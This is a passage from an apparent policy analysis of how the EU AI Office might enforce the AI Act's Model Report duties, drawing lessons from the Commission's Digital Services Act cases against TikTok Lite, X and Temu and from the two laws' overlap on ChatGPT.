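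Companies stress cooperation. Tom Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in the region, told The Next Web that it had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act. Google said it was "dedicated to meeting all applicable rules". The Commission is sympathetic to this approach, describing its informal dialogues with companies as a way to "support providers' efforts" as well as to check compliance.

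The companies have a serious argument for informal cooperation. Engineers may explain a failed test more freely in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked for admissions. A company can also rerun a bad test within weeks, whereas it could contest a fine in court for years. OpenAI's report about the German wiki, which it may not have been required to make, supports this argument. But some providers stayed out of the informal dialogues altogether, and the Office reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the July break-ins were insufficient.

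Cooperation probably works best when a company knows what will happen if it refuses. Christoph suggests judging the dialogues by what the first ones produce. Companies will take the process seriously if the result is commitments that the Commission makes binding, but will conclude that the Commission wants to avoid a fight if they see only vague assurances.

### The record of the Digital Services Act

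The Commission has already been receiving risk assessments from powerful companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for three years. The first 19 large platforms and search engines came under the law's strictest duties in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they had an effect because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission would investigate.

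Three cases show what the Commission found easiest to act on:

| Case | Opened | Outcome | What the case turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw a rewards scheme, August 2024 | TikTok had launched the scheme without properly assessing its risks first, in the Commission's view |
| X | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading blue check marks, a poor public archive of adverts, and barriers to researchers seeking data |
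| Temu | October 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, July 2025 | A risk assessment based on general information about the industry, not on Temu's own marketplace |

The Commission's first fine, against X, took two years and did not concern the quality of a risk assessment. The Commission had also been examining how X handled illegal content and disinformation, which is closer to the subject of a Model Report, but it had not decided those questions when it imposed the fine. It settled the TikTok Lite case in 105 days, partly because an official can easily see that a company has launched something without the required assessment.

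The Temu case is the most encouraging for the AI Office because officials judged the substance of a risk assessment using their own evidence. A mystery shopping exercise found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys, which made it hard to defend an assessment based on general information about the industry. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an evaluation by the Office's own testers.

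We can't use the DSA to estimate how many people such reviews need, because the Commission does not appear to have said how many of the DSA team's staff read risk assessments. But that team has more people and experience than the AI Office, and its first fine was still for the simpler breaches. More staff alone would probably not bring the AI Office quick rulings on the quality of Model Reports, and its first fine may well be for an incomplete answer or a missing document.

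If the AI Office took as long as the DSA team did to impose its first fine, counting from the start of its enforcement powers, the fine would come in about November 2028. By then, a company releasing a new flagship model every three months would have released nine more. X was still using its check marks when the Commission fined it, but a fine over a Model Report might concern a model that newer ones had long since replaced.

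In other ways, too, the AI Office has a harder job:

- **Public evidence.** Large platforms must publish versions of their risk assessments and pay for a yearly independent audit. The first reports became public in November 2024, and researchers could then criticise them. The AI Act requires neither publication of a Model Report nor an audit.
- **Money.** The Commission charges large platforms a fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The AI Office depends on the EU budget.
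- **Fines.** The maximum under the DSA is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for providers of AI models.

The two laws now overlap on ChatGPT, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary to cover how OpenAI builds its models. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. OpenAI will have to publish an audited risk assessment of ChatGPT while sending the AI Office confidential reports on the underlying models. An official who read both could discover any contradictions between them.
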